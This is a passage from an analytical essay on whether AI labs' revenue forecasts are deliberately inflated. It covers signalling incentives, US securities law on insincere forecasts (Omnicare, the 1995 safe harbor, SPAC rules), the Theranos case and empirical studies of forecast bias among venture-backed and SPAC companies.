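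AI labs' revenue is extremely hard to predict, and OpenAI in particular has needed cash, so these results suggest that the labs' forecasts will be optimistic. But the companies studied differ from the labs. They issued their forecasts an average of 191 days before the end of the financial year, rather than two years ahead. Rogers and Stocken also deliberately left out the motive to exaggerate when raising money, because earlier work by Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found that forecasts in those circumstances were unbiased, with the threat of lawsuits severe. That finding counts against the assumption that fundraising must inflate forecasts. Forecasts by start-ups, covered in the later discussion of other companies, may be a closer comparison.

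Labs also have to go back to investors repeatedly. In an earlier model by Stocken, managers who make repeated forecasts almost always tell the truth if they are patient, if results are a good enough guide to whether their forecasts were truthful, and if investors judge them over a long enough record.

Padding a revenue target is a bad deal for a lab that will soon need more money than it is raising now. A lab worth $1.25 trillion that raises $20 billion sells 1.6% of itself. If padding lifts the price by 10%, it sells only 1.45%, which saves the existing owners about $1.8 billion. But if investors discover the padding before the next round and value the lab at 10% below $1.25 trillion, the markdown costs the owners about $2.2 billion in a $20 billion round and about $6.7 billion in a $60 billion round. Padding is a better deal for a lab in its last or largest round, and for one that might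 not survive without the money.

However, the punishment must come soon enough to deter managers. Nobody can compare a 2028 forecast with the full year's revenue until early 2029, and a lab that raises money twice a year will have raised about four more rounds by then. If it misses the forecast, its managers can blame a chip shortage or a price war, and investors may never know whether the managers believed the figure. Managers therefore have more freedom to overstate distant forecasts, though earlier results still limit them. If Anthropic booked only $60 billion in 2027, few investors would still believe a forecast of $200 billion for 2028.

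### Why the next quarter's figure may be too low

When a forecast covers only the next few months, managers can have an incentive to state a figure lower than they expect. A high figure helps only for the few weeks until everyone sees the result, and a small miss can do a lot of damage. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the example of Cisco, which shook the technology sector when it fell short of its 2000 earnings projections by a few cents per share.

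Suppose a lab's managers think next quarter's revenue is equally likely to be anywhere from $10 billion to $14 billion, and that each dollar of revenue below their stated figure hurts them three times as much as each dollar above it. They do best to state $11 billion, which they have only a one-in-four chance of missing, even though they expect $12 billion. Anthropic's statement that second-quarter sales "could reach at least" $10.9 billion reads like a figure of this kind. But investors can learn to expect this. They will then add $1 billion to whatever the lab says and be disappointed by a quarter that only matches the stated figure.

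The same managers can therefore have reason to forecast too low for the next quarter and too high for the year after next. If they do both, the two forecasts will imply steeper growth than the managers expect.

### Rivals and suppliers are listening too

A forecast that reaches investors usually reaches competitors too, officially or through leaks. Smith's lecture describes a 1994 model by Gigler in which this makes the forecast more credible. A company has to raise a fixed sum by selling stock. If it reports strong demand, it can sell a smaller share of itself, but its competitor also hears the report and produces more, which cuts the company's profit. If only investors heard the report, the company would always claim strong demand, and they would learn nothing. When the competitor hears it too, exaggerating can reduce the company's profit, so investors can believe the report up to a point.

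It isn't clear whether rivals' reactions give AI labs a reason to state high forecasts or to avoid them. A $200 billion forecast from Anthropic might encourage OpenAI and Google to build more data centres, and managers who feared this would avoid stating such a figure. But they might also hope it would persuade a rival's investors to back Anthropic as the likely winner, in which case they would want the figure to leak.

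Investors can compare rival labs' forecasts. Wolitzky describes how two well-informed speakers can keep each other honest if the listener believes them when they agree and assumes something that hurts them both when they don't. That requires both speakers to know the same facts, but OpenAI and Anthropic each know only their own order book, so if one forecasts twice as much revenue as the other, both may be right. Investors can at least ask whether the two forecasts count the same customers twice. Comparison can also encourage labs to inflate their forecasts, since a lab that gives an honest figure seems to be growing more slowly than a rival that gives an inflated one.

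Suppliers have more reason to want an accurate forecast, because a chip maker or data-centre owner that reserves capacity for a lab needs to know whether the lab will be able to pay. A high forecast helps the lab secure that capacity, but the lab still owes the money if it signs for more than its customers turn out to need. Its managers should therefore want suppliers to be only slightly too optimistic. This restraint is weaker when the supplier owns shares in the lab, as Google and Nvidia do in Anthropic, because the supplier also gains from a high valuation.

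### What outsiders could look for

Each of these accounts has consequences that someone outside the labs could in principle observe.

| If this is what shapes the figures | Outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| Cheap talk | Valuations barely move when a lab replaces one high forecast with a higher one, but fall sharply if it gives a low one |
| Padding that investors expect | Investors' own estimates sit below the labs' forecasts by a fairly steady percentage, and a lab that stops padding loses value at first |
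| A cost of lying | Forecasts become more modest when penalties or scrutiny increase, and the most ambitious ones bunch around the same number |
| Checkable facts | Labs volunteer their good figures, and investors mark down a lab that withholds what its rivals disclose |
| Later checking | Forecasts overshoot more at longer horizons, and more when a lab is short of cash |
| Fear of a small miss | Quarterly results land slightly above the stated figure much more often than below it |
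| Rivals listening | Figures that managers expect competitors to see are lower than those they give investors in confidence |

Some of these patterns would also appear if managers were honest but too optimistic. Their forecasts would overshoot more at longer horizons, because the error from a slightly high growth rate compounds. Optimism alone is a less likely explanation if a lab regularly beats its quarterly figures but misses its distant ones, since optimism should raise both sets of forecasts. Even then, a few beaten quarters would be weak evidence, because growth in this business has surprised nearly everyone.

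A change in incentives without a change in the business would be better evidence, and Anthropic's listing in November came close to that. The company now publishes results every quarter, and far more people can sue it over a misleading statement, but its customers and models were much the same a week before the listing and a week after. If fear of being caught had been holding its forecasts down all along, any new long-range figure should be more cautious relative to its sales than the one from August, or the company should stop giving such figures. It would be hard to interpret a decision to stop, though, because a listed company's lawyers would probably recommend it even to managers who had believed every number.

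## What does the law say about forecasts that managers do not believe?

American law allows managers to make forecasts that turn out to be wrong, but generally not forecasts they don't believe. A company that forecasts revenue of $200 billion and sells $120 billion has done nothing illegal if its managers believed the forecast. If they privately expected $120 billion, they may have committed fraud. Their legal risk depends on where they made the forecast, and listed companies have a legal protection that can cover even a figure their managers knew to be false.

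### Fraud in a private share sale

The main federal rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 1942. It forbids false statements of material fact, and misleading half-truths, in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Shares in a private company are securities, so the rule applies to OpenAI's funding rounds and to trading in Anthropic's stock.

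An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 must prove that a statement was false or misleading, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it. They must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or, in most courts, was reckless about whether it was true. Since 1995, investors have had to give specific facts pointing to that knowledge or recklessness before they can demand the company's documents. That is a serious obstacle in a dispute over a forecast, because the best evidence of what managers expected is usually in those documents. The SEC can subpoena these documents before it sues, and it doesn't have to prove that anybody relied on the forecast or lost money.

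Investors in a private round can also ask the company to promise in the contract that it prepared its business plan in good faith. The model share-purchase agreement of the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, lets a company make this promise without promising the results. An investor who later found a much lower internal forecast could then sue for breach of contract. But investors who still own shares in the lab have a reason not to sue, since they would be helping to pay their own damages.

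### When an opinion counts as false

Nobody can know in 2026 whether a forecast for 2028 is true, so courts treat it much like an opinion. The leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2015. Berman Tabacco's *Supreme Court Holds That Statements of Opinion May Support Claims of Liability* (2015) describes how Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, twice said in a registration statement that it believed it was complying with federal and state law. Pension funds sued, arguing that it wasn't.

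Omnicare's investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who bought shares sue over false or misleading registration statements. It is stricter than Rule 10b-5. Hunton's *Omnicare Clarifies Standards for Liability for Statements of Opinion Under Section 11* explains that buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to defraud them or that they relied on what it wrote. An appeals court had ruled that Omnicare could be liable simply because its opinion was wrong. The Supreme Court rejected this but left investors three ways to challenge an opinion, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2015).

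Suppose a lab writes, "We believe revenue will reach $200 billion in 2028, because customers have already signed contracts for half of it."

- The statement is false if the managers don't believe it, for example because they expect $130 billion.
- It is also false if the contracts cover only a tenth of the revenue, even if the managers sincerely expect $200 billion. The opinion then contains a false fact.
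- It may be misleading if the lab leaves out something important about how it arrived at the opinion. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that the missing facts must conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. Investors would probably assume that somebody had modelled 2028 revenue. If nobody had, or if the finance team had done so and got $130 billion, the lab might have to disclose that.

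The last possibility matters when managers disagree. If the chief executive believes in $200 billion and the finance chief expects $130 billion, investors would struggle to prove that the chief executive was lying, but they could argue that the company should have disclosed the lower estimate. They wouldn't always win. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that reasonable investors don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. A company needn't report one junior lawyer's doubts when several senior lawyers had none.

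Investors can win damages over an insincere opinion only if it also misled them about its subject. If managers expect $130 billion in revenue, forecast $200 billion, and then reach $200 billion by luck, a Section 11 claim over the forecast would probably fail, even though the managers did not meet the expectation test for sincerity.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied *Omnicare* to Rule 10b-5 in 2016. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, did the same in 2017. Investors suing under the rule must still prove a guilty state of mind, so a chief executive who carelessly but sincerely repeats a bad forecast is less likely to be held liable under Rule 10b-5 than under Section 11.

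### The shield for listed companies

In 1995 Congress created a *safe harbor* for forward-looking statements, including revenue forecasts, because it worried that companies were keeping quiet about the future for fear of lawsuits. The safe harbor applies in two main cases. In the first, the company labels the statement as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings about what could make the result different. In the second, the investor fails to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

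Many courts have read this "or" to mean that a company with good enough warnings is protected whatever its managers believed, so a judge can dismiss the case without asking whether they were sincere. Legal scholars have criticised this reading because it protects deliberate lies. Some courts limit it by examining the warnings more closely. In a 2015 case about Harman, an audio-equipment maker, the appeals court in Washington held that a warning isn't meaningful if it misleads investors about something that has already happened. A lab could therefore lose its protection if it warns that it "may" lose a large customer that has already left.

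The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits the protection to companies that must file regular reports with the SEC and to people acting or speaking on their behalf, which excludes most private companies, including OpenAI. Congress also excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering and those in financial statements that follow standard accounting rules. The safe harbor applies only in private lawsuits, so it doesn't restrict the SEC or criminal prosecutors.

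| Where a lab gives a forecast | Main law investors could use | 1995 safe harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round | Rule 10b-5 | No, unless the company already reports to the SEC |
| Registration statement for an IPO | Section 11 | No |
| Private meeting before an IPO | Rule 10b-5 | No |
| Results call after listing | Rule 10b-5 | Yes, with adequate warnings or without proof of actual knowledge |

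Anthropic therefore gained some protection by listing. More people can now sue it, but giving them a long-range forecast carries less legal risk than it did in August. This makes it harder to use the listing to test whether fear of lawsuits restrains forecasts, because a bolder forecast afterward might only reflect the new protection.

Companies outside the safe harbor have an older, judge-made defence called *bespeaks caution*. Under it, a reasonable investor can't be misled by a forecast accompanied by specific warnings that it may fail. The best-known case involved bonds that Donald Trump's company sold to build the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. The casino didn't earn enough to pay its debts, although the prospectus had stated a belief that it would. A federal appeals court threw out the bondholders' suit in 1993 because the prospectus had also described at length how the casino might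 fail.

Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, says that private companies can use this defence too, although the standards vary between courts. It adds that the company must generally have made the statement without intending to deceive investors. So OpenAI has less room than a listed company to defend a forecast its managers don't believe, but good reason to add warnings to one they do.

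### The SPAC exception and the SEC's response

Companies that wanted to publish forecasts while going public used to get around the IPO exclusion by merging with a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a shell company that lists on a stock exchange, raises cash, and then merges with a private business, which becomes publicly traded without a conventional IPO. Many companies took the view that the safe harbor covered forecasts made in connection with these mergers. Amanda Rose, a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the issue, contrasts the two routes in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*. She finds it unsurprising that companies holding IPOs don't share projections, since the safe harbor doesn't protect them.

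In January 2024 the SEC adopted rules that took the safe harbor away from SPACs. It also required those that publish projections to explain who prepared them, why, and on what assumptions. They must state whether the projections still reflect the views of management or the board and, if not, why they are publishing them. That is close to a legal version of the expectation test. An equivalent statement from an AI lab would settle much of the uncertainty over whether a leaked figure was a base case, an upside case or an out-of-date plan. (Many SPAC forecasts turned out far too high, which the discussion of other companies' records takes up.)

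### How forecasts reach IPO investors anyway

The law allows a company to put a revenue forecast in its IPO filing. Under a 1979 SEC rule, the forecast isn't fraudulent if the company had a reasonable basis for it and gave it in good faith. Companies still tend to leave forecasts out, because missing one exposes them to a lawsuit under Section 11.

Big investors still want forecasts, and they usually get them through the banks selling the shares. Before an IPO, managers explain the business to analysts at these banks. The analysts build their own revenue models, and the banks pass the conclusions on to large clients. Managers can influence these models without publishing a forecast, for instance by telling an analyst that an assumption looks too high.

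During its 2012 IPO, Facebook added a passage to its prospectus about users moving to phones, where it showed fewer advertisements. It also gave the banks' analysts lower revenue guidance by telephone. The analysts cut their forecasts, and large investors heard about the cuts while most small ones didn't. Massachusetts fined Morgan Stanley, the lead bank, $5 million for its part. The private figures were more pessimistic than the prospectus, so what a company tells investors privately isn't necessarily inflated.

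Anthropic also shared bad news in private briefings. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that the company told potential IPO investors at a meeting in San Francisco that its growth was slowing. Some left expecting that Anthropic would have to restrain its valuation. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes the finance chief, Krishna Rao, trying to reassure major investors about the slowdown. Existing private investors knew even more, since they had already seen the company's projections.

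The forecast of $685 billion for 2030 came from Goldman Sachs, the first bank named on the cover of Anthropic's registration statement. Goldman's analysts may have drawn on what managers told them, on their own assumptions, or on both. If the number proves far too high, investors will have trouble blaming Anthropic, because Anthropic never published it. Other analysts are further removed from the company. On the day of the listing, the investment bank Needham predicted a share price of $150, 81% above the IPO price, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. That prediction was Needham's opinion of the shares and tells us little about what Anthropic's managers expected.

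### What Anthropic put in its filing

The forward-looking material in Anthropic's S-1 is mostly a list of things that could go wrong. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors, and Chakravorti (2026) puts them at 69,800 words in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

One of the risk factors does state an expectation, that Anthropic's costs would increase and its losses would continue. This prediction carries little legal risk, since no shareholder will sue over an unexpected profit. It is also not obviously the managers' best guess for every quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, before the third-quarter loss. A company can therefore benefit from being too pessimistic in a filing, just as it can benefit from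 being too optimistic in a pitch to investors, and the managers' real expectation may lie between the two.

The filing is more useful for the facts that support or undermine a forecast. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that many customers pay for what they use and have no multiyear commitments, although Anthropic has made long commitments to buy computing. So Anthropic can't point to signed contracts for much of its 2028 revenue, and its forecast must rest largely on what managers think customers will buy.

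The first public version of Anthropic's S-1 stopped at the end of June, so some critics suspected the company of hiding its third-quarter results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this unlikely because only 26 days had passed since the quarter ended, in his view too little time to prepare full results to the standard the filing required. He expected the next amendment to include them. That amendment came about a week later, before the shares went on sale, and included the results, with revenue of $17.0 billion.

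Anthropic also put a video presentation for investors on its IPO website, with a chapter on its financial model, so small investors could see at least part of the pitch.

In IPO filings, companies normally tell readers not to treat forward-looking statements as predictions. A joke template by the law firm Cooley keeps this standard wording, along with a sentence in which the company says it based its statements primarily on its "current expectations and projections". A company that uses that sentence is claiming to believe its forecasts. After *Omnicare*, if its managers had privately abandoned a forecast that the sentence covers, investors would have something definite to sue over.

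### Theranos and the two sets of projections

The prosecution of Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, and Ramesh Balwani, its president, shows what evidence of an insincere forecast can look like. They raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors. According to the federal indictment, they said Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014 and about $1 billion in 2015, when they knew that revenue would be negligible or modest. The SEC alleged in its 2018 complaint that revenue from operations in 2014 was little more than $100,000.

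Theranos also gave an investment fund a revenue projection for 2015 that was more than 12 times as high as the one it gave a firm valuing its stock options. According to John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* (2018), Balwani sent the fund, Partner Fund Management, a spreadsheet that projected revenue of $261 million in 2014 and $1.68 billion in 2015. Six weeks later the company's controller, Danise Yam, sent the valuation firm projections of $50 million and $134 million.

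People at Theranos may not have believed the lower projections either. Companies have a reason to give a low figure to a firm that values stock options, because a lower valuation lets employees buy shares more cheaply. From the two spreadsheets alone, we could suspect that managers had raised one figure and lowered the other. But even Yam's lower projection of $50 million for 2014 was about 500 times what the SEC said Theranos earned. A miss that large, for a year that had only just begun, makes sincere optimism hard to believe.

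A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 of one count of conspiracy and three counts of wire fraud against investors, and another jury convicted Balwani that July. Wire fraud is a general criminal offence, so prosecutors didn't need to rely on securities law. We can't tell from the verdicts how much the projections mattered, because the jurors also heard about other deceptions, such as Holmes giving investors reports with drug companies' logos on them, as though those companies had endorsed the technology. She testified that Balwani was responsible for the financial projections, which illustrates how hard it can be to tell whose belief a company's forecast expresses.

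An AI lab that exaggerated its forecasts would be harder to prosecute than Theranos, which promised investors large sales within a year and had almost none. Anthropic sold $17.0 billion of AI in a single quarter, and a prosecutor would have to prove what its managers privately thought about customers' spending two years later.

### Why a vague target is hard to challenge

Suppose a lab's chief executive expects revenue of $130 billion in 2028 and sees a 15% chance of $200 billion. "We expect $200 billion" would be a lie. "Revenue could reach $200 billion" would be true, and so would "we are aiming for $200 billion" if the lab really is trying to get there. Either of these true statements could still mislead investors if the lab left out how unlikely it thought that outcome was, but the investors would have to prove what the lab knew. If the chief executive won't lower the number, a careful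 lawyer can still reword the forecast as a goal or a possibility.

Leaked reports tend to leave out whether a company "expects" a figure or "aims for" it, just as they leave out the label on an upside case. An outsider who reasons that managers wouldn't dare to lie may therefore be relying on a statement the managers never made. The threat of a lawsuit is a better reason to believe a forecast when a named executive gives an exact figure and says without conditions that the company expects to reach it. It is a stronger reason still to believe statements about past sales and signed contracts, because a court can compare them with the accounts.

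Even when a forecast is a plain lie, the expected damages may be small compared with the gain. In the earlier example of a $20 billion round, padding the forecast gained the existing owners about $1.8 billion. If the buyers have a 5% chance of winning that money back in court, the lab's expected cost is $90 million plus legal fees. Executives have more to fear from prison or a ban on running public companies, because shareholders' money can't cover those penalties. But prosecutors would need much stronger evidence than a missed target.

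The lack of court cases is therefore weak evidence that managers are sincere. Investors have little to sue over until a forecast fails, and managers could avoid a lawsuit whether they were sincerely optimistic or carefully exaggerating. A suit that survived a judge's first review would be far more informative, even if the lab eventually won, because investors could then demand the internal forecasts from the weeks when managers were giving out the higher figure.

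## How biased are the forecasts of other companies raising money, and is the bias deliberate?

Companies that raise money usually forecast more revenue than they earn, especially several years ahead. The average overshoot ranges from about 6% for fairly large venture-backed companies forecasting one year ahead to 300% or more for companies with unproven products or hardly any sales. Some of the overshoot is probably deliberate. But small businesses overshoot by nearly as much when only researchers see their forecasts, so a forecast that proves far too high is weak evidence that managers didn't believe it.

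### Venture-backed companies

Christopher Armstrong, Antonio Dávila, George Foster and John Hand (2007) studied American start-ups in VentureOne, a database of private companies seeking venture capital. They compared managers' forecasts for up to five years ahead with actual results. According to IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary from Dávila's business school, managers overstated profit by an average of 35% one year ahead, 67% three years ahead and 122% five years ahead.

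One-year revenue forecasts were slightly too low, and five-year forecasts were far too high. The errors varied widely by industry. Biotechnology companies overstated revenue by 49% at one year and 305% at five, while retailers understated it by 41% at one year and overstated it by only 3% at five. The researchers chose these two industries because investors can easily compare one retailer with another but struggle to value a patent or other intellectual property.

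An overestimate of annual growth compounds, so forecasts can overshoot by more each year even if managers don't exaggerate more about distant years, where they have more freedom to. Suppose a company's sales double every year, but its managers expect them to grow 2.65-fold a year. Their forecast will be about 32% too high after one year and about 300% too high after five.

*Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups* (Sievers and Mokwa, 2012) uses documents that German venture capital investors gathered while vetting companies. The start-ups greatly overestimated revenue and costs at every horizon from one to five years. They underestimated their profit for the first year and overestimated it for every later year.

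*The sandwich game* (Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues, 2021) studied 320 revenue forecasts from 82 companies that had already received money from a large European venture capital firm. The firm required these companies to forecast their revenue at the start of each year. Revenue fell short of the forecast 68% of the time, and the average overshoot was 22%.

That average depends heavily on the formula. The researchers divided the gap between forecast and actual revenue by the sum of the two, which limits the influence of extreme cases, and converted the result into a percentage. If they had divided the gap by actual revenue, the average overshoot would have been 605%, because a few companies earned almost nothing, including one that had forecast more than 1,400 times what it earned.

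The researchers also found that, after adjusting for differences such as company age and size, forecasts by founders who still ran their companies were 15% too high, compared with 27% for chief executives hired from outside. Before that adjustment, the founders' forecasts were slightly more optimistic, because founders tended to run younger and smaller companies. The adjusted difference is only just statistically significant, but the researchers found a difference in the same direction in a second sample.

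That second sample came from another European investor and covered 148 forecasts by 51 companies, whose assets were typically about 25 times as large. The forecasts overshot by only about 6% on average.

### Companies that listed through SPACs

Forecasts by companies that merged with SPACs are easier to study because they were published. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, by Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, examined about two decades of these mergers. Four in five came with financial projections, which ran nearly four years ahead on average. Of the revenue forecasts old enough to check, companies had met only 35%.

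That hit rate is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because managers who always forecast their median expectation would reach it only about half the time. Those who forecast a mean, like the manager in the earlier example, could reach it even less often.

The projected growth rates are harder to excuse. SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently held ordinary IPOs grew by an average of 41%. Only about 3% of those IPO companies achieved the growth rate in the average five-year SPAC projection.

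*Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar, 2023) shows that a minority of companies account for most of the overestimation. Among the 231 companies with both forecast and actual revenue for the first financial year after the merger, forecasts exceeded actual revenue by 119% on average, but the median was only 5%. A quarter of the companies beat their forecasts by more than 5%.

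The least accurate forecasts came from companies with little revenue. The quarter of companies that projected the fastest growth had average revenue of less than $5 million in the year before the merger, and they overshot by an average of 387%. The quarter that projected the slowest growth had average revenue of $670 million and overshot by 26%. When the researchers controlled for earlier revenue, a higher projected growth rate no longer predicted a larger overshoot.

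### The case that managers do it on purpose

Armstrong and his co-authors thought that the start-ups biased their forecasts strategically. In their data, one-year forecasts understated revenue and understated costs even more. The low costs made a company look frugal, while the modest sales gave investors a reason to put in more money. Forecasts for three and five years ahead overstated both, and the inflated revenue raised the forecast profit and made the company look more valuable. Optimism alone would not explain this pattern, because managers who were simply too optimistic should have overestimated next year's sales as well.

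The German start-ups overestimated next year's sales. In a seminar abstract, Sievers pointed out that the German data contained no "strategically" understated one-year forecasts, which weakens the argument based on the bias changing direction.

Other results from Germany fit deliberate exaggeration better. Teams with management experience overestimated by more, although experience would presumably reduce naive optimism. Forecasts were also more accurate when a start-up's assets were easier to verify, or when its lead investor was an established company, which may have known the industry well. Managers may exaggerate less when investors are likely to catch them. But companies with verifiable assets may also have more predictable sales, in which case even honest managers would make smaller errors.

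Some entrepreneurs admit to choosing a number for its effect. One told Collewaert and colleagues that a forecast of 8 million in revenue for 2023 was "an engineered number", and that the company would have had no money if the forecast had been 3 million. The same person insisted that the figure wasn't wrong and that there was a rationale for how to reach it. An investor told the researchers that a plan always has to be ambitious, because a company with a negative plan will grow even more slowly than the plan predicts. That investor wanted the forecast to serve as a goal, and so may not have been misled by an ambitious one.

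Collewaert and her co-authors also ran an experiment that specified what the forecaster believed. They asked 198 people with experience of running a business to imagine being a chief executive whose best estimate of next year's revenue was $800,000, within a possible range of $750,000 to $900,000. One group read that the chief executive wanted to seem credible and that investors would quickly notice an inaccurate forecast. On average, they chose to show investors a forecast of $822,000. The average was $846,000 in the other group, who read that the chief executive wanted to look extremely ambitious and that investors couldn't detect an inaccurate forecast.

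Both averages are above the best estimate, but the middle of the possible range was $825,000, so the first group may have thought it was being fair. The difference of about $24,000 between the groups is better evidence of deliberate bias, because both had the same information about revenue. People seem to inflate a forecast when ambition matters and nobody can catch them. The inflation for this imaginary company was about 3%, far less than 22% or 305%.

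The SPAC companies' behaviour after merging also looks strategic. Blankespoor and colleagues found that only 38% issued any guidance in the year after merging, and that guidance looked ahead about seven months on average. This suggests that the companies had published their earlier, longer forecasts to win support for the merger. However, a company can have strategic reasons for when it publishes a forecast and still believe the numbers.

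If managers inflate forecasts to raise money, the inflation should help them raise it, but the evidence is mixed. Dambra and colleagues found that small investors bought more shares in SPAC companies that projected faster growth, while large investors showed no consistent response. In the first European sample, companies whose forecasts were too high were no more likely to raise another round. The venture capital firm also moved them into a higher risk category, which Collewaert and her co-authors interpret as a penalty for exaggerating. But these companies had also sold less than they planned, and an investor might downgrade them for that alone.

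### Forecasts that no investor sees

If managers exaggerate mainly to impress investors, their forecasts should be less biased when investors won't see them. *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2025) reports on 18,060 forecasts collected from 6,594 American businesses between 2019 and 2024. Owners predicted how much revenue they would receive through a particular payments company over the next three months. They usually earned $25 if their forecast was within 10% of the actual revenue, which the researchers checked in the payments company's records.

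The American forecasts were 16% too high on average. Calculated the same way as the European figure, the overshoot was about 18%, close to the 22% in the forecasts that European venture-backed companies gave their investor. The comparison is rough, because the American forecasts covered three months rather than a year and the median American business had two employees. But it suggests that much of the European overshoot could have arisen even if the companies had not been trying to impress an investor.

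In three of the ten survey rounds, the researchers randomly varied the reward for accuracy from nothing to $400. Among owners who could win more than $200, the average bias almost disappeared because their forecasts moved down until they were too low about as often as too high. These owners spent longer on the question, but their errors were about as large as before. By contrast, when the researchers asked owners to look up their recent sales before forecasting, the largest errors shrank in both directions.

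Bloom and his co-authors suggest that owners are partly aware of their optimism and keep it up because it motivates them, their employees or their investors. An owner might forecast $110,000 when nothing depends on the answer and $100,000 when $400 depends on it, and sincerely mean both. A lab's managers could similarly have one figure in mind while pitching to investors and a more cautious one while signing contracts, without feeling that they had lied.

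### Persuading oneself first

Managers who need to persuade investors may first persuade themselves. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested this idea with people who had just taken an intelligence test. Some learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Before anyone tried to do so, the researchers privately asked all participants how likely they were to be among the top two in their group.

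The researchers used a method that rewards honest answers. In its standard form, a participant states the probability that they are in the top two, say 60%, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is above 60, the participant gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning a prize. If it is below 60, they win the prize only if they are in the top two. Suppose someone thinks their chance is 40% but says 60%. If the computer draws 50, they are left with what they believe is a 40% chance of winning instead of a 50% chance.

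In an earlier version of the paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016) report that people who expected to persuade others were 50% more overconfident in these private answers and adjusted their beliefs less when they received objective feedback. More confident people were also more persuasive face to face. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect in a separate experiment, where participants also looked for information in ways likely to bring them flattering feedback.

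If the same thing happens to managers, the need to raise money inflates their forecasts, and they sincerely believe the inflated figures. Their internal outlook would then be as inflated as the figure they show investors, so comparing the two would not reveal the bias. The betting test might not reveal it either, since the participants stayed overconfident even with a prize at stake.

Financial incentives did make the business owners in Bloom's study less optimistic, but they weren't preparing to pitch to anyone. Forecasting a company's revenue is also very different from judging your own performance on an intelligence test. Finance staff who never meet investors can object to a chief executive's forecast, whereas nobody could correct the test participants' opinions of themselves. On the other hand, a chief executive may spend months pitching, which leaves more time for self-persuasion.

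### Why founders may be optimists anyway

Founders can also be too optimistic because pessimists don't start companies. Suppose 100 people consider the same business, which would actually bring in $10 million a year. Twenty of them estimate $4 million, and twenty each estimate $7 million, $10 million, $13 million and $16 million, so their average estimate is correct. But if only those who expect at least $12 million go ahead, the 40 founders will expect $14.5 million on average, which is 45% too much. If investors then back only the founders with the highest forecasts, the funded founders will expect $16 million, which is 60% too much.

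The founders in this example are the people whose errors happened to be in the hopeful direction, though nobody lied or started with a general tendency towards optimism. A similar selection probably happens at AI labs, since someone who expected little from AI had little reason to found or join a lab.

*Forecasting Errors of New Venture Survival* (2014) provides some evidence that entrepreneurs are especially hopeful about their own businesses. Entrepreneurs in the United States and Finland overestimated their chances of survival, and their expectations barely predicted which businesses survived. Those who also estimated the chances of a typical new business were less overoptimistic about it than about their own.

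The founders' caution in the European study is consistent with this. Collewaert and her co-authors accept that founders may privately be more overconfident than hired chief executives. They think founders exaggerate less to investors because founders care more about a long relationship with them. If they're right, a founder and a hired chief executive could show investors the same figure while the founder believed more of it.

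### The companies missing from the data

Researchers can calculate a forecast's error only if they know the company's later revenue, and companies that fail often stop reporting it. The first European sample shrank from 179 investments to 82 companies after the researchers removed those with only one year of forecasts or with missing data. The remaining companies were similar to the full group in age and stage of development, but that doesn't show their forecasts were equally accurate.

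Companies that drop out may well have had the worst forecasts. *The Relevance of Biases in Management Forecasts for Failure Prediction* (Sievers and Mokwa, 2012), a second paper on German start-ups, estimated how inflated each company's forecasts were before investors put money in. Companies with larger estimated errors failed significantly more often.

Leaving out failed companies can greatly understate the bias in forecasts. Suppose ten start-ups each forecast revenue of $10 million in year five. Six survive and earn $5 million each, while four close and earn nothing. The survivors' forecasts were 100% too high. All ten companies forecast a total of $100 million and earned $30 million, so their combined forecast was 233% too high.

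Which of these numbers is fairer depends on whether the forecast was meant to account for the chance of failure. A start-up's plan usually assumes that the company will raise the money it is asking for and stay in business. If investors understand that, a founder who sees a 40% chance of failure can honestly show them the revenue expected if the company survives, and investors must allow for failure themselves.

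OpenAI and Anthropic pose the opposite problem. Outsiders study their forecasts because both companies grew exceptionally fast, and companies chosen for fast growth have probably beaten at least some of their early forecasts. A lab that planned to grow as fast but closed after two years would get much less attention.

### How much to take off a lab's forecast

Guy Kawasaki, a Silicon Valley investor, has a rule of adding a year to entrepreneurs' delivery times and multiplying their projections by 0.1, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How investors and entrepreneurs can successfully play the forecasting game*. Tom Vanacker, one of Collewaert's co-authors, considers that far too harsh and suggests taking off about 20%. Correcting exactly for a 22% overshoot would mean taking off 18%, because 100 divided by 122 is 0.82.

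Applied to a forecast of $200 billion, the different corrections give wildly different answers:

| Correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|
| Kawasaki's rule, without the extra year | $20 billion |
| Biotechnology start-ups, five years ahead | $49 billion |
| SPAC companies with the slowest projected growth, average | $159 billion |
| First European sample, one year ahead | $164 billion |
| Second European sample, one year ahead | $188 billion |
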